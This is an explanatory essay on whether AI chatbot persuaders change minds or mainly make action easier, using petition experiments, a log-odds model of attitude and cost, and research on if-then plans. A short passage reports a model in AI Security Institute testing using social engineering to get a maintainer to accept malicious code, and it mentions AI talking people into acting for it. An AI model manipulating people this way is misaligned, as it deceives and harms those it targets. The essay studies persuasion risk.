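# Do AI persuaders change minds or make it easier to act?

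## What it means to persuade by argument or by making action easier

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, to change what people think or do. Most of the research concerns what they think. People rate a political proposal before and after discussing it with a chatbot, and researchers compare the ratings. In a newer and smaller group of experiments, researchers also record whether people then sign something or give money. A conversation can change a person's opinion or prompt them to act without doing both.

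Suppose a woman in Britain wants the government to protect trees better. She agrees with a petition for this from the Woodland Trust, a conservation charity, but has never signed it. One evening she talks with a chatbot about the petition for about seven minutes, then enters her name and email address on the petition page and signs.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, set up this situation in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions, including the Woodland Trust's. Some participants already supported the petition they were given and others did not. Each rated it on a seven-point scale, chatted with an AI model and rated it again. For most participants, the researchers instructed the model to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted with it about something neutral,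 as a comparison. To sign, people had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

### Three explanations of one signature

According to the belief explanation, the conversation changed one of the woman's beliefs. Perhaps the chatbot told her a fact about ancient woodland that she did not know, and she came to care enough to sign. Or she may have thought petitions were useless until the chatbot described one that had worked. The political scientists Rosenstone and Hansen observe in *Mobilization, Participation, and Democracy in America* that signing a petition requires some sense that the cause is not hopeless, and an AI can provide that sense by argument.

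If the chatbot worked by making action easier, her views on trees and petitions did not change, and signing became less trouble. She may not have known that this petition existed or where to find it, or she may have been putting it off. The chatbot gave her the link, told her what the form would ask for, and perhaps got her to choose a time and place to fill it in, which psychologists call an if-then plan.

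According to the request explanation, she signed because she was asked to for the first time, and the arguments and the link were incidental. Asking can have a large effect by itself. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, worked with Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket near Boston. In some periods the bell-ringers rang silently and avoided eye contact. In others they greeted each shopper and said "please give today." The words conveyed nothing about the charity, and the collecting kettle was as easy to reach either way, yet the spoken request raised giving by 45 to 69 per cent. It also drove people away. When only one of the two main doors had a speaking bell-ringer, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the request's effect to the emotion it stirs, though they grant that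 a model based on social pressure could also account for their results. The request came from a person standing a few feet away, so the study doesn't show whether a typed request from a chatbot would have any similar effect.

This division predates chatbots. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) asked why people stay out of politics. According to Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper, its answers were that people can't, that they don't want to, or that nobody asked them. These correspond to how hard it is to act, what a person believes, and whether anyone asks. The *Fogg Behavior Model*, a scheme for people who design products and services, calls the same parts ability, motivation and prompt, and adds that a person acts only when all three are present at the same moment. If that is right, both explanations can sometimes hold, since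 the same conversation could move one person by giving her a reason to act and her neighbour by giving him the link he needs. The dispute is over whether AI systems mostly supply reasons or mostly make it easier to act.

The three explanations predict different results. If AI persuaders work by changing beliefs, people's ratings should rise, and the conversations with the best arguments should bring in the most signatures. If they work by making action easier, the signatures should come mostly from people who already agreed, and help should matter more for a difficult action than for an easy one. If people act because they are asked, nearly any conversation that includes the request should do about as well as any other.

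These categories overlap somewhat in real conversations. "You can sign here," with a link, is both a request and practical help. Telling the woman that the form takes a minute changes her belief about how much effort acting takes, but it gives her no new reason to want the trees protected, so it fits better under making action easier.

### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true. Psychologists who study action are most interested in what the glossary of *Health Behavior and Health Education* calls behavioural beliefs, which are beliefs about how likely an act is to bring about some outcome, such as the belief that a signature will help to save a wood. An attitude is how favourably a person regards a thing or a proposal, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. An intention is a decision or a stated plan to do something. *Theory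 of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) treats it as an indication of how hard someone is willing to try. Behaviour is the act itself. A participant who says she would like to sign and then abandons the form halfway intended to sign but did not. The intention-behaviour gap is the shortfall between what people intend and what they then do.

Ajzen insists that a measure of intention must match the act it is meant to predict, so a researcher who wants to predict gifts to the Red Cross should ask about giving to the Red Cross, not about giving in general or about helping. Measures of attitude need the same care, because the woman has one attitude to protecting trees, another to the Woodland Trust's petition and a third to signing it tonight. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. A participant could come to see signing as more worthwhile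 without changing her answers to those questions, so an unchanged rating does not by itself rule out every change of belief.

Persuading the unconvinced means changing the attitude of someone who is undecided or opposed, while mobilising the sympathetic means getting someone to act on a view they already hold. Rosenstone and Hansen use "mobilisation" more broadly, for anything leaders do that makes a person more likely to take part, which would include changing their mind. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting the evidence on AI because the two tasks start with different people. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement, found four reasons people stayed away from a mass demonstration: they didn't sympathise with the movement, no one had tried to recruit them, they lacked the motivation, or something stood in their way. Only the first requires persuading people to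 support the cause.

### What an action costs, and what an AI could do about it

The cost of acting is everything the action demands of the person who takes it. Rosenstone and Hansen count money, time, skill and self-confidence among the demands of politics. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014), which is about people's dealings with government, distinguishes the work of finding out about a programme, the work of complying with its rules, and the psychological burden of taking part, such as stigma and stress. Together these lists cover most of what could stop a willing person from acting.

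Money is the most obvious cost of acting. An AI can seldom pay it, but it can suggest a cheaper option. Moynihan and colleagues mention students from poor families who do not apply to selective colleges because they do not know they qualify for an application fee waiver. A chatbot could tell such students about the waiver, or suggest that someone hesitating over a £20 donation give £2 instead.

Forms, documents and queues take time and effort. An AI can do much of this work by filling in the forms using what the user has already told it, leaving her to check the result and press send.

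Working out what to do takes effort, which experienced people tend to overlook. Rosenstone and Hansen point out that to write to a senator, a citizen has to identify the senator, look up the address and compose a persuasive message, which is daunting for people with little schooling but easy for graduates. A chatbot can do all three tasks in one reply.

Social and moral discomfort is a less visible obstacle to action. Some Americans who probably qualified for food stamps told researchers they did not want to be seen shopping with them. An AI could answer such a person's questions in private or write the awkward email to the welfare office. It could also ease discomfort that discourages dishonesty. A man who wants a refund he is not owed may balk at writing a false statement himself but mind less about sending one that a chatbot wrote.

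How much it helps to make an action easier depends on what was making it hard. According to the Fogg Behavior Model's *Ability* page, how simple an action is depends on the resource the person has least of at that moment. An action that takes ten minutes is not simple for someone who does not have ten minutes, even if it is cheap. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the effect of a burden also depends on how people see it, and that a burden that looks minor to the official who designed it can have dramatic effects on the people who face it.

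A single message can both argue for an action and make it easier in several ways. *聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a piece from the website The Conversation, describes an imagined user who mentions sleeping badly. The chatbot recommends a new sleeping drug, says it will cost only $15 after insurance, and offers to book an online consultation for two o'clock the next day, when the user is free. The recommendation is a short argument. The price removes a worry about money, and the offer to book takes care of the planning and most of the effort. If the user says yes, the exchange doesn't show which part led to the decision.

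Human organisers have long made it easier for people to act. Rosenstone and Hansen say that political leaders "subsidize" participation by handing out registration forms and absentee ballots, driving people to the polls, providing child care during meetings and supplying the text of letters to Congress. A chatbot can take over the forms and letters more easily than the driving.

All of these are burdens on the target, but AI also lowers the persuader's costs. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of one conversation with a voter at about five cents. Recruiting the voter costs far more, and with advertisements on Meta's platforms the total came to $3.68 per conversation. If a conversation moves votes by about 5 percentage points, as in the paper's survey experiments, twenty conversations yield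 one extra vote, at $74. Recruiting through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, lowered the figure to $48, compared with roughly $100 per vote for conventional campaigning. The estimate assumes that people who click on an advertisement respond like participants in a survey. Even if it is exactly right, it measures only the campaign's spending. Cheap conversations let a campaign reach more people, whether those people then act because of an argument, a link or a request.

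### How to read the experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned about a fifth of their participants to a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, and the rest to conversations meant to persuade. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in everything but the conversation, including the share of people who love trees. Apart from chance variation, any later difference between the groups is therefore due to the conversation.

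That difference is the treatment effect. If 20 in every 100 people in the control group sign and 30 in every 100 in the treated group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. (The same figures make a 50 per cent increase, which sounds bigger.) Ratings have no natural unit, so researchers often give the effect on them as a standardised effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

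The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points is a *d* of 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person then scores higher than about 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues use a measure similar to *d*, dividing each person's change in rating by the spread of ratings before the conversation.

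A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. One study by Hackenburg and colleagues combined five AI models with three kinds of conversation to make fifteen versions, then correlated each version's effect on attitudes with its effect on signing. This *r* shows whether the versions that changed minds most also had the largest effects on signing, but not whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

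Random assignment can show whether a conversation caused people to act, but not which part of it did. A conversation meant to persuade contains arguments, encouragement and a request, while a control chat about sweeteners contains none of them. A higher rate of signing therefore fits any of the explanations unless an experiment varies the parts separately or looks at who signed.

### What a test of opinions would miss

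Much of the worry about persuasive AI is about what it could get people to do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one of the more dramatic scenarios, in which an AI that cannot yet do much in the world by itself talks people into doing things for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also frames its research around actions, asking in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) what AI can get people to do. In the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's opinion of the code mattered only because it could affect whether the code was accepted.

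Tests of persuasion often measure only opinion. For questions of opinion, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes having a model argue for a stance and measuring how far it can move people from their initial one. This is a sensible way to measure changed minds, but it would record no influence on the woman with the petition, because her answer is "yes" both before and after, even though she has now signed. If the cost or the request explanation is right about many people, such a test will miss the most influence where the most sympathisers have not yet acted.

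Whether AI persuaders change minds or make it easier to act also affects what to guard against. If they change beliefs, the natural safeguard is to check that what they tell people is true. But that check wouldn't catch influence that comes from providing a correct link or an accurately completed form. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Giving someone a form that is already filled in need not involve either reasons or deception.

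## How attitude and cost combine to produce action

The simplest formal model of action subtracts the cost of an act from the strength of a person's attitude. Psychologists call it the Campbell paradigm, after Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1963 that the difficulties a person will put up with for an attitude show how strong it is. Someone who plants trees every weekend has shown much more commitment to woodland than someone who tells a pollster that it matters.

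Campbell first used a strict scale on which anyone who does a hard thing also does every easier thing. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare this to a maths test that runs from addition to integration. Real people are less orderly, so when Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig revived the idea in 2010 they turned to a model by Georg Rasch, which gives only the probability of each act:

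ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

Here *p* is the probability that a person acts, *θ* (theta) is the strength of her attitude and *δ* (delta) is the cost of the action. The left-hand side is the log-odds of acting. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.25. The natural logarithm, ln, turns odds into a number that is 0 at a 50 per cent chance, negative below that and positive above it. The probability itself is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), where e is about 2.72. A person whose attitude equals the cost has an even chance of acting, and each extra unit of attitude multiplies her odds by e.

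Neither attitude nor cost has a natural zero. Adding ten to every attitude and every cost would change nothing, so Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, insist that each makes sense only relative to the other. In their main example, organ donation, about 10 per cent of people become donors in countries where they have to opt in, and about 90 per cent do where they have to opt out. If the average attitude is the same in both, the difference in cost is about 4.4 units of log-odds. That is a large difference for the effort of posting a card, but the cost also includes making up one's mind, which is unpleasant, and departing from the default, which can feel like departing from what everyone else does.

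Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour includes a related factor, perceived control, which is how easy or hard a person thinks an act would be for her. Together with her attitude to the act and the social pressure she feels, it shapes her intention. In the Campbell model, cost is a property of the action and is roughly the same for everyone in a society. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that signing a petition takes one minute, her perceived control rises but the cost doesn't change. Ajzen's theory uses her attitude to signing the petition, while the Campbell model uses her attitude to a goal, such as protecting trees.

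### Three people and one petition

Suppose an opponent of a petition has an attitude of −2, an undecided person 0 and a supporter 2, and that signing has a cost of 3. A chatbot then supplies a link and fills in part of the form, which lowers the cost to 2.

| Attitude | Chance of signing at cost 3 | Chance of signing at cost 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
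| 0 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 |

The cost fell by the same amount for all three, which raised their odds of signing by the same factor, but the supporter accounts for almost three-quarters of the total gain in probability. A small change in attitude or cost changes the probability of signing, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50 per cent and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 100 per cent. The opponent is therefore still almost certain not to sign, although her probability grew by the largest ratio. It was multiplied by 2.7, compared with 1.9 for the supporter.

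The pattern reverses when the action is very easy. If the cost drops from −2 to −3, the supporter's chance of acting rises from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent and the opponent's from 50 to 73.1. So the people who move most, in percentage points, are those who started near an even chance of acting, whether they are supporters or opponents.

### Why one action cannot separate the explanations

Suppose instead that the chatbot supplies no link but argues well. The cost stays at 3 and every attitude rises by 1, to −1, 1 and 3. Attitude minus cost is again −4, −2 and 0, so the three people sign with the same probabilities as before: 1.8, 11.9 and 50 per cent. Raising attitudes by 0.5 and lowering the cost by 0.5 would also give these probabilities. A bigger sample can't show which of these changes occurred, because they all produce the same signing rates.

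A gain concentrated among supporters does not prove the cost explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among prior supporters, but their main analysis measured it in percentage points, and on that scale a uniform rise in attitudes gives the same result. A larger gain among supporters in log-odds would show that the conversation did not shift everyone equally, but not whether supporters had found the arguments or the link more useful.

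A second action can distinguish between the two explanations if the chatbot did nothing to make that action easier. Suppose that giving money to the same charity has a cost of 4. Before the conversation, the three people's probabilities of giving are 0.2, 1.8 and 11.9 per cent. If the conversation only made the petition easier to sign, these probabilities stay the same. If it raised each person's attitude by 1, they rise to 0.7, 4.7 and 26.9 per cent.

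Henn, Otto and Kaiser, in *Positive Spillover*, use this reasoning to explain why a change in one green habit sometimes comes with changes in others. They cite Poortinga and colleagues' study of a charge for single-use shopping bags. People brought their own bags more often, but this was not accompanied by less packaging, driving or water use. We would expect this pattern when the relative cost of one action has changed and attitudes have not.

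For the opposite case, Henn and colleagues compared surveys from 2001 and 2010 in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Thirty behaviours became more common, by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and they estimate that environmental attitudes rose by 0.21 units. They left out one item, reading about environmental issues, which had jumped from 7.6 to 44.3 per cent. That is a rise of about 2.3 in log-odds, more than ten times the estimated rise in attitudes, and it looks much more like one activity becoming easier than a general change in attitude.

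The surveys illustrate the test but only weakly confirm it. Henn and colleagues scored attitudes from the same thirty behaviours, so the rise in attitude is largely the same measurement as the rise in behaviour. They also surveyed different people in the two years, and they concede that imperfect sampling could explain the difference.

If nearly everyone already takes the second action, it has little room to rise, as with reusing shopping bags, which 98 per cent of the 2001 sample already did. The new belief must also be relevant to that action. A woman who has just learned that petitions sometimes work may sign more petitions but give no more money. Measuring only her donations would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had not changed her beliefs. Her response to a second petition for the same cause, without a link, would show the change.

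### What each explanation predicts

The equation has no term for whether a person is asked to act. One way to add one is to multiply the chance of acting by the chance that the person considers acting. Suppose that signing costs 3 and only half of people would think of the petition unprompted. The three people then sign with probabilities of 0.3, 2.4 and 13.4 per cent, and asking everyone doubles these probabilities. Most of the gain again comes from the supporter, so being asked could also explain this pattern. A request might also work by making refusal awkward, which in the equation would have the same effect as lowering the cost of signing, at least while the conversation lasts.

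| | Belief explanation | Cost explanation | Request explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs more often | Mostly people near an even chance | Mostly people near an even chance | Mostly willing people who had not thought of it |
| Other actions for the same cause | Rise, if the new belief bears on them | No change | No change |
| Attitude ratings | Rise | No change | No change |
| A new opportunity weeks later, with no chatbot | More likely to act while the belief lasts | No change, unless the help still applies | No change |

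In the Campbell model, ticking a box on a questionnaire is itself an act, though a very easy one. A supporter may already be ticking the highest number, so a rise in her attitude can show only in her other actions. An opponent's ratings can rise long before she is close to signing. A uniform rise in attitude could therefore produce higher ratings among opponents and more signatures among supporters, even though these at first look like the results of two separate processes.

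The prediction about delay applies to new opportunities to act, because a signature stays on the petition whatever prompted it. But some of those who signed might have done so anyway. If the chatbot mainly prompted people who had been putting off signing, some of the control group will sign in the following weeks and the difference between the groups will shrink.

The cost and request explanations predict the same results for most of the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give some people a bare request and others a request with a link and a completed form. Help should matter more as actions get harder, but only up to a point. If an action has a cost of 8, reducing it to 7 still leaves even the supporter with less than a 1 per cent chance of acting.

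### Does attitude matter less when an action is costly?

In the equation, each unit of attitude adds the same amount to the log-odds of acting, whatever the action's cost. Many psychologists doubt this. According to the low-cost hypothesis, attitudes guide behaviour mainly when acting on them is inexpensive and convenient. *Green and Greenback* (Diekmann and Preisendörfer, 2003) found support for the hypothesis in a survey of 2,307 Germans. Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) ran an online experiment with real money and found that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when the cost was low.

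How much attitude seems to matter also depends on the scale of measurement. In the petition example, the supporter is 26 percentage points more likely to sign than the opponent when the cost of signing is 3, and 48 points more likely when it is 2. Attitude seems to matter more at the lower cost, even though the equation gives it the same effect on the log-odds at every cost. A study is evidence against the model only if it finds that attitude matters less at high cost in log-odds as well.

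Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2021), in *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, found that environmental attitudes predicted people's choices less well as the bonus for the polluting option grew. Most of their 1,536 participants made 25 choices between a bonus of 20 to 100 cents that came with carbon emissions of up to about 20 pounds and an option with neither. The consequences were real, because the researchers bought and retired emission certificates according to what people chose. The result held in an analysis of log-odds, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the published odds ratio for each unit of bonus rounds to 1.00.

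Attitudes also predicted the choice better when more carbon was at stake. Each additional pound of carbon raised the odds ratio for attitude by about 6 per cent, or roughly threefold over the full range. Some of this is unsurprising, since turning down money does nothing for the climate when no carbon is involved. But the Campbell equation has no term for how much an action achieves. A chatbot that convinces someone her signature will make a difference might make her existing attitude count for more, without making her care more about trees.

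Kaiser and colleagues dispute the low-cost hypothesis, citing an analysis of 3,338 people by Kaiser and Schultz. In that analysis, attitude and behaviour correlated at 0.54, and the strength of the link did not depend on how difficult the behaviour was, once behaviours that almost everyone or almost no one did were excluded. They add that the model describes about 95 per cent of people adequately, at least for environmental behaviour. This is a substantial reply, but Wyss and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they changed the price of a single kind of choice, whereas different behaviours differ in much besides their cost. The equation is probably approximately right, but less reliable when two actions differ greatly in cost. If attitudes do matter less when an action is costly, minds could change without any increase in a costly second action, so the second action should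 cost about as much as the first.

### Is the model circular?

Campbell worried that his proposal was circular. If researchers infer a woman's attitude from her signing petitions, they cannot then use that attitude to explain why she signs them. Kaiser and Wilson answer that the acts used to measure an attitude must be different from the acts it is supposed to explain. They measured attitudes to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale from 44 survey answers about the two candidates before the 1984 American presidential election, then predicted how people would report having voted. They predicted 87 per cent of reported votes correctly, compared with the 58 per cent they would have got right by always guessing Reagan. This answers the objection, although few attitudes are as close to the act they predict as opinions of two candidates are to a vote between them.

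### When acting changes the attitude

Two older theories, which Henn and colleagues summarise, suggest that actions can also shape attitudes. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by noticing what they do, so a woman who has signed a petition for trees may conclude that she is the sort of person who cares about them. In Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable to behave inconsistently, and she could relieve that discomfort by bringing her views or later behaviour into line with the signature.

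If either is right, a chatbot that only supplied a link could still strengthen attitudes. The woman signs because signing is easy, comes to care more because she has signed, and gives money the following week. Her donation would then look like evidence for the belief explanation. An earlier action can also make a later one less likely, which could hide a real change of mind. Henn and colleagues mention households that joined a green power programme and then used more electricity.

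Henn and colleagues regard the evidence that one action changes the next in these ways as weak or mixed. Part of the apparent effect comes from selection, because people who sign tend to hold stronger attitudes in the first place. If a large population had equal numbers of the three people described earlier, with signing at a cost of 3 and giving at a cost of 4, 10 per cent of signers would give money and only 4 per cent of non-signers would, even if signing changed nobody's attitude. Arnold and Kaiser have argued similarly that the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which agreeing to a small request seems to make people readier to grant a larger one, is a pseudo-effect.

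Random assignment removes the selection problem as long as researchers compare everyone who had the persuasive conversation with everyone who had the control chat, rather than signers with non-signers. To find out whether the attitude or the action changed first, they can ask for ratings after the conversation but before the form appears, when signing cannot yet have affected the answers. The order may still be unclear, because a participant who has already told the chatbot "yes, I'll sign" might infer her opinion from having agreed.

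## What plans and practical help do for people who already agree

Many people who say they will do something never do it. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) describes a review by Sheeran of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 per cent of those who intended to act did not, and only 7 per cent of those who intended not to act acted anyway. The intention-behaviour gap consists mostly of people who intend to act but don't, like the woman who agreed with the petition and had never signed it. If AI persuaders work by making action easier, these are the people they should get to act. Psychologists and economists have been trying to do this without AI since the 1960s, and have often checked the results against medical or electoral records.

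### How well intentions predict behaviour

Intentions predict behaviour better than most things psychologists measure. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of 422 studies, in which the average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53. Squaring that gives 0.28, so differences in intention account for 28 per cent of the differences in behaviour.

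Even a correlation this strong may overstate how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. A man who has gone running every Sunday for ten years intends to run this Sunday and almost certainly will, but his habit explains both. Persuading his neighbour to form the same intention would not give the neighbour the habit. Behaviour can also influence its supposed cause. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reports that financial knowledge correlates at 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour, but at only 0.09 when researchers measure the knowledge first and the behaviour afterwards. This may be because people learn about money by managing it.

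Experiments avoid these problems by changing people's intentions and then measuring their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by a *d* of 0.66 and changed behaviour by a *d* of 0.36.

If the whole correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour were causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is very close to the observed 0.36. So the figures of 0.66 and 0.36 don't show that intentions influence behaviour less than the correlations suggest, though researchers often cite them as evidence of this. A better reason for doubt is that programmes designed to motivate people often also teach skills or deal with obstacles,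 so some of the 0.36 may not be due to intentions.

The discrepancy is clearer for beliefs, which are a step further from action. Students who believe that ability can grow tend to do better academically. But programmes that try to instil this belief barely affect performance, and Albarracín and colleagues report that the effect is just as small (*d* = 0.04) in experiments that did change the belief. Exam results are harder to change than whether someone signs a petition, so this finding is a reason to doubt the belief explanation but doesn't refute it.

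Prestwich and colleagues think that some people who intend to act lack the means, some put other goals first on the day, and some never work out when or how to act. In one study, 70 per cent of women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so said they forgot. In another, 45 per cent of people who had failed to exercise as they intended said they were too busy. People do forget intentions quickly, though forgetting is also a convenient excuse. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention.

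### How an if-then plan works

In the 1990s the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that willing people would act more often if they made a kind of plan he called an implementation intention. An ordinary intention states what a person wants to do, such as "I will sign the petition." To form an implementation intention, she picks an action that serves that goal and mentally links it to a good moment for doing it, such as "If I have finished dinner, then I will open my laptop and sign."

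Gollwitzer and his colleagues believe that choosing in advance when to act has two effects. The chosen moment comes to mind more readily, so the person is more likely to notice it when it arrives. They then start quickly, without deciding again, because the situation triggers the response, much as it does with a habit.

Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment on the first effect, in which participants had to collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how to collect it, and half planned how to spend it. Everyone then did an apparently unrelated task, judging as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Those who had planned the trip were quicker to recognise words connected with the route, such as "corridor". Later, 80 per cent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others, and the quicker recognition statistically accounted for the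 difference.

A variation of the coupon study also tested whether making a plan links a place to an action. Participants briefly saw a word for the coupon's location before the word "collect". The link between the location and collecting was stronger among people who had made a plan, and 64 per cent of them collected the coupon, compared with 39 per cent of people who had only the goal. Plans also seem to work without much concentration. In a study of people dependent on heroin, a plan for writing a CV made them more likely to finish it by the deadline, whether or not they still had withdrawal symptoms.

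Making a plan can change what people do while hardly changing what they say they want, so plans do not seem to work by making people keener. Across 13 studies, forming a plan strengthened people's intentions by a *d* of only 0.10, and plans have helped even when nearly everyone had already given the highest possible rating for intention.

### Is a plan a form of practical help?

Part of the work of acting is deciding when and how to do it. Someone who plans ahead still does that work, only earlier. If a chatbot proposes the plan, it saves her some of that work, but the rest of what she has to do stays the same. In the coupon experiments, for example, the room was equally far away for everyone.

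The evidence suggests that plans mainly help people remember to act at the right time. If planning made an action seem easier, people should become more confident that they could do it, but across nine studies their confidence rose by only *d* = 0.10. In the previous section's model of action, a plan works much like a reminder that a person sets for herself. It mostly raises the chance that she considers acting when she can, and leaves her attitude and the difficulty of acting about the same.

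However, a plan seems to do more than link a place with an action. In another experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, one group planned to reach the experimenter by way of a cafeteria, and another only practised associating the place with the action. Both groups did equally well that day. When they received the same goal a week later, with no new plan or practice, the planners did better. Planning may also make it easier to act because a person who has already decided no longer has to make up her mind, and so has less chance to talk herself out of it.

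### How much plans help

Much of the enthusiasm for plans comes from a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran. Across 94 tests with 8,461 people, forming a plan improved performance (*d* = 0.65). Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect because journals tend to publish successes, but Prestwich and colleagues reply that 49 per cent of the studies were unpublished and had found effects of similar size. The effect was also similar whether performance was measured objectively (*d* = 0.67) or self-reported (*d* = 0.63).

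Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The effect on action was the smallest, at 0.27, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry that summarises the analysis. The average across all outcomes was 0.36. One correction for publication bias, which adds in the small studies that seem to be missing, barely changed that average (0.35). Another, which weighs several models of how bias might arise, cut it to 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.22.

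Estimates for healthy eating have fallen in the same way. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, cite three earlier analyses that found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. The last fell to 0.12 after correction for publication bias. Their own analysis included only plans that linked a situation to a response, and only control groups that researchers had also encouraged to eat better. People who made plans reported eating 0.29 of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day, or about 23 grams. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found an average effect of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 without the outliers. Their corrections for bias gave estimates from 0.15 to 0.39.

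The tests in the 2006 analysis had about 90 people each on average, and small studies are more likely to produce large effects by chance. The true average effect on behaviour is probably nearer 0.2 than 0.65. That is still useful for an exercise that takes a minute or two.

Plans help most when people already want to reach the goal. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when participants were highly motivated, and also when plans had an if-then form or participants had rehearsed them. In a laboratory experiment, the plan's effect depended on the goal. Participants who had planned to solve puzzles quickly were fastest only if the experimenters had also primed the goal of being quick by first showing them words such as "rapid".

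Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020) build this into a general theory in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*. Before people decide on a goal, they weigh whether it is worth pursuing and are fairly open to information on both sides, so they need reasons. Once they have decided, they turn to when, where and how to act, and become less receptive to doubts about the goal. At that stage they need help carrying out the decision.

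### Trials that counted shots, votes and gym visits

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Yale students either frightening or mild booklets about tetanus. All the students learned that they could get a free vaccination on campus. Half also received a map showing the health centre and were asked to look through their weekly timetable for a good time to go. About 28 per cent of these students got the shot, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The frightening booklets made students more favourable to vaccination and more inclined to have it, but no more likely to go. In a further group that received the map and the timetable request but no message about the danger of tetanus, nobody went.

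Much of the dispute over AI persuasion was already present in this small study, where the message that changed attitudes most had the least effect on behaviour. But each main group had only about thirty students, and the percentages are based on nine vaccinations. The trial also combined a plan with practical help, so it cannot show which mattered more. Final-year students presumably knew where the health centre was, which suggests that choosing a time mattered more than the map.

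Milkman, Beshears and colleagues separated the effect of planning from the effect of information more cleanly in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (2011). They worked with a large firm that offered its employees free flu shots at work. Every employee in the trial received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also had a space to write the date the employee planned to go, and others had a space for the date and time. Of the employees who got the plain letter, 33.1 per cent were vaccinated. The date prompt added 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and the date-and-time prompt added 4.2. Since everyone had the same reminder and facts, the 4.2 points came from the invitation to plan.

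Asking people when they will act is also a request to act, so the request explanation could account for some of these effects. According to *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 tests, simply asking people whether they intend or expect to do something changes their behaviour by a *d* of 0.24, or 0.15 after correction for publication bias. The corrected figure is as large as the lower of the two corrected estimates for plans.

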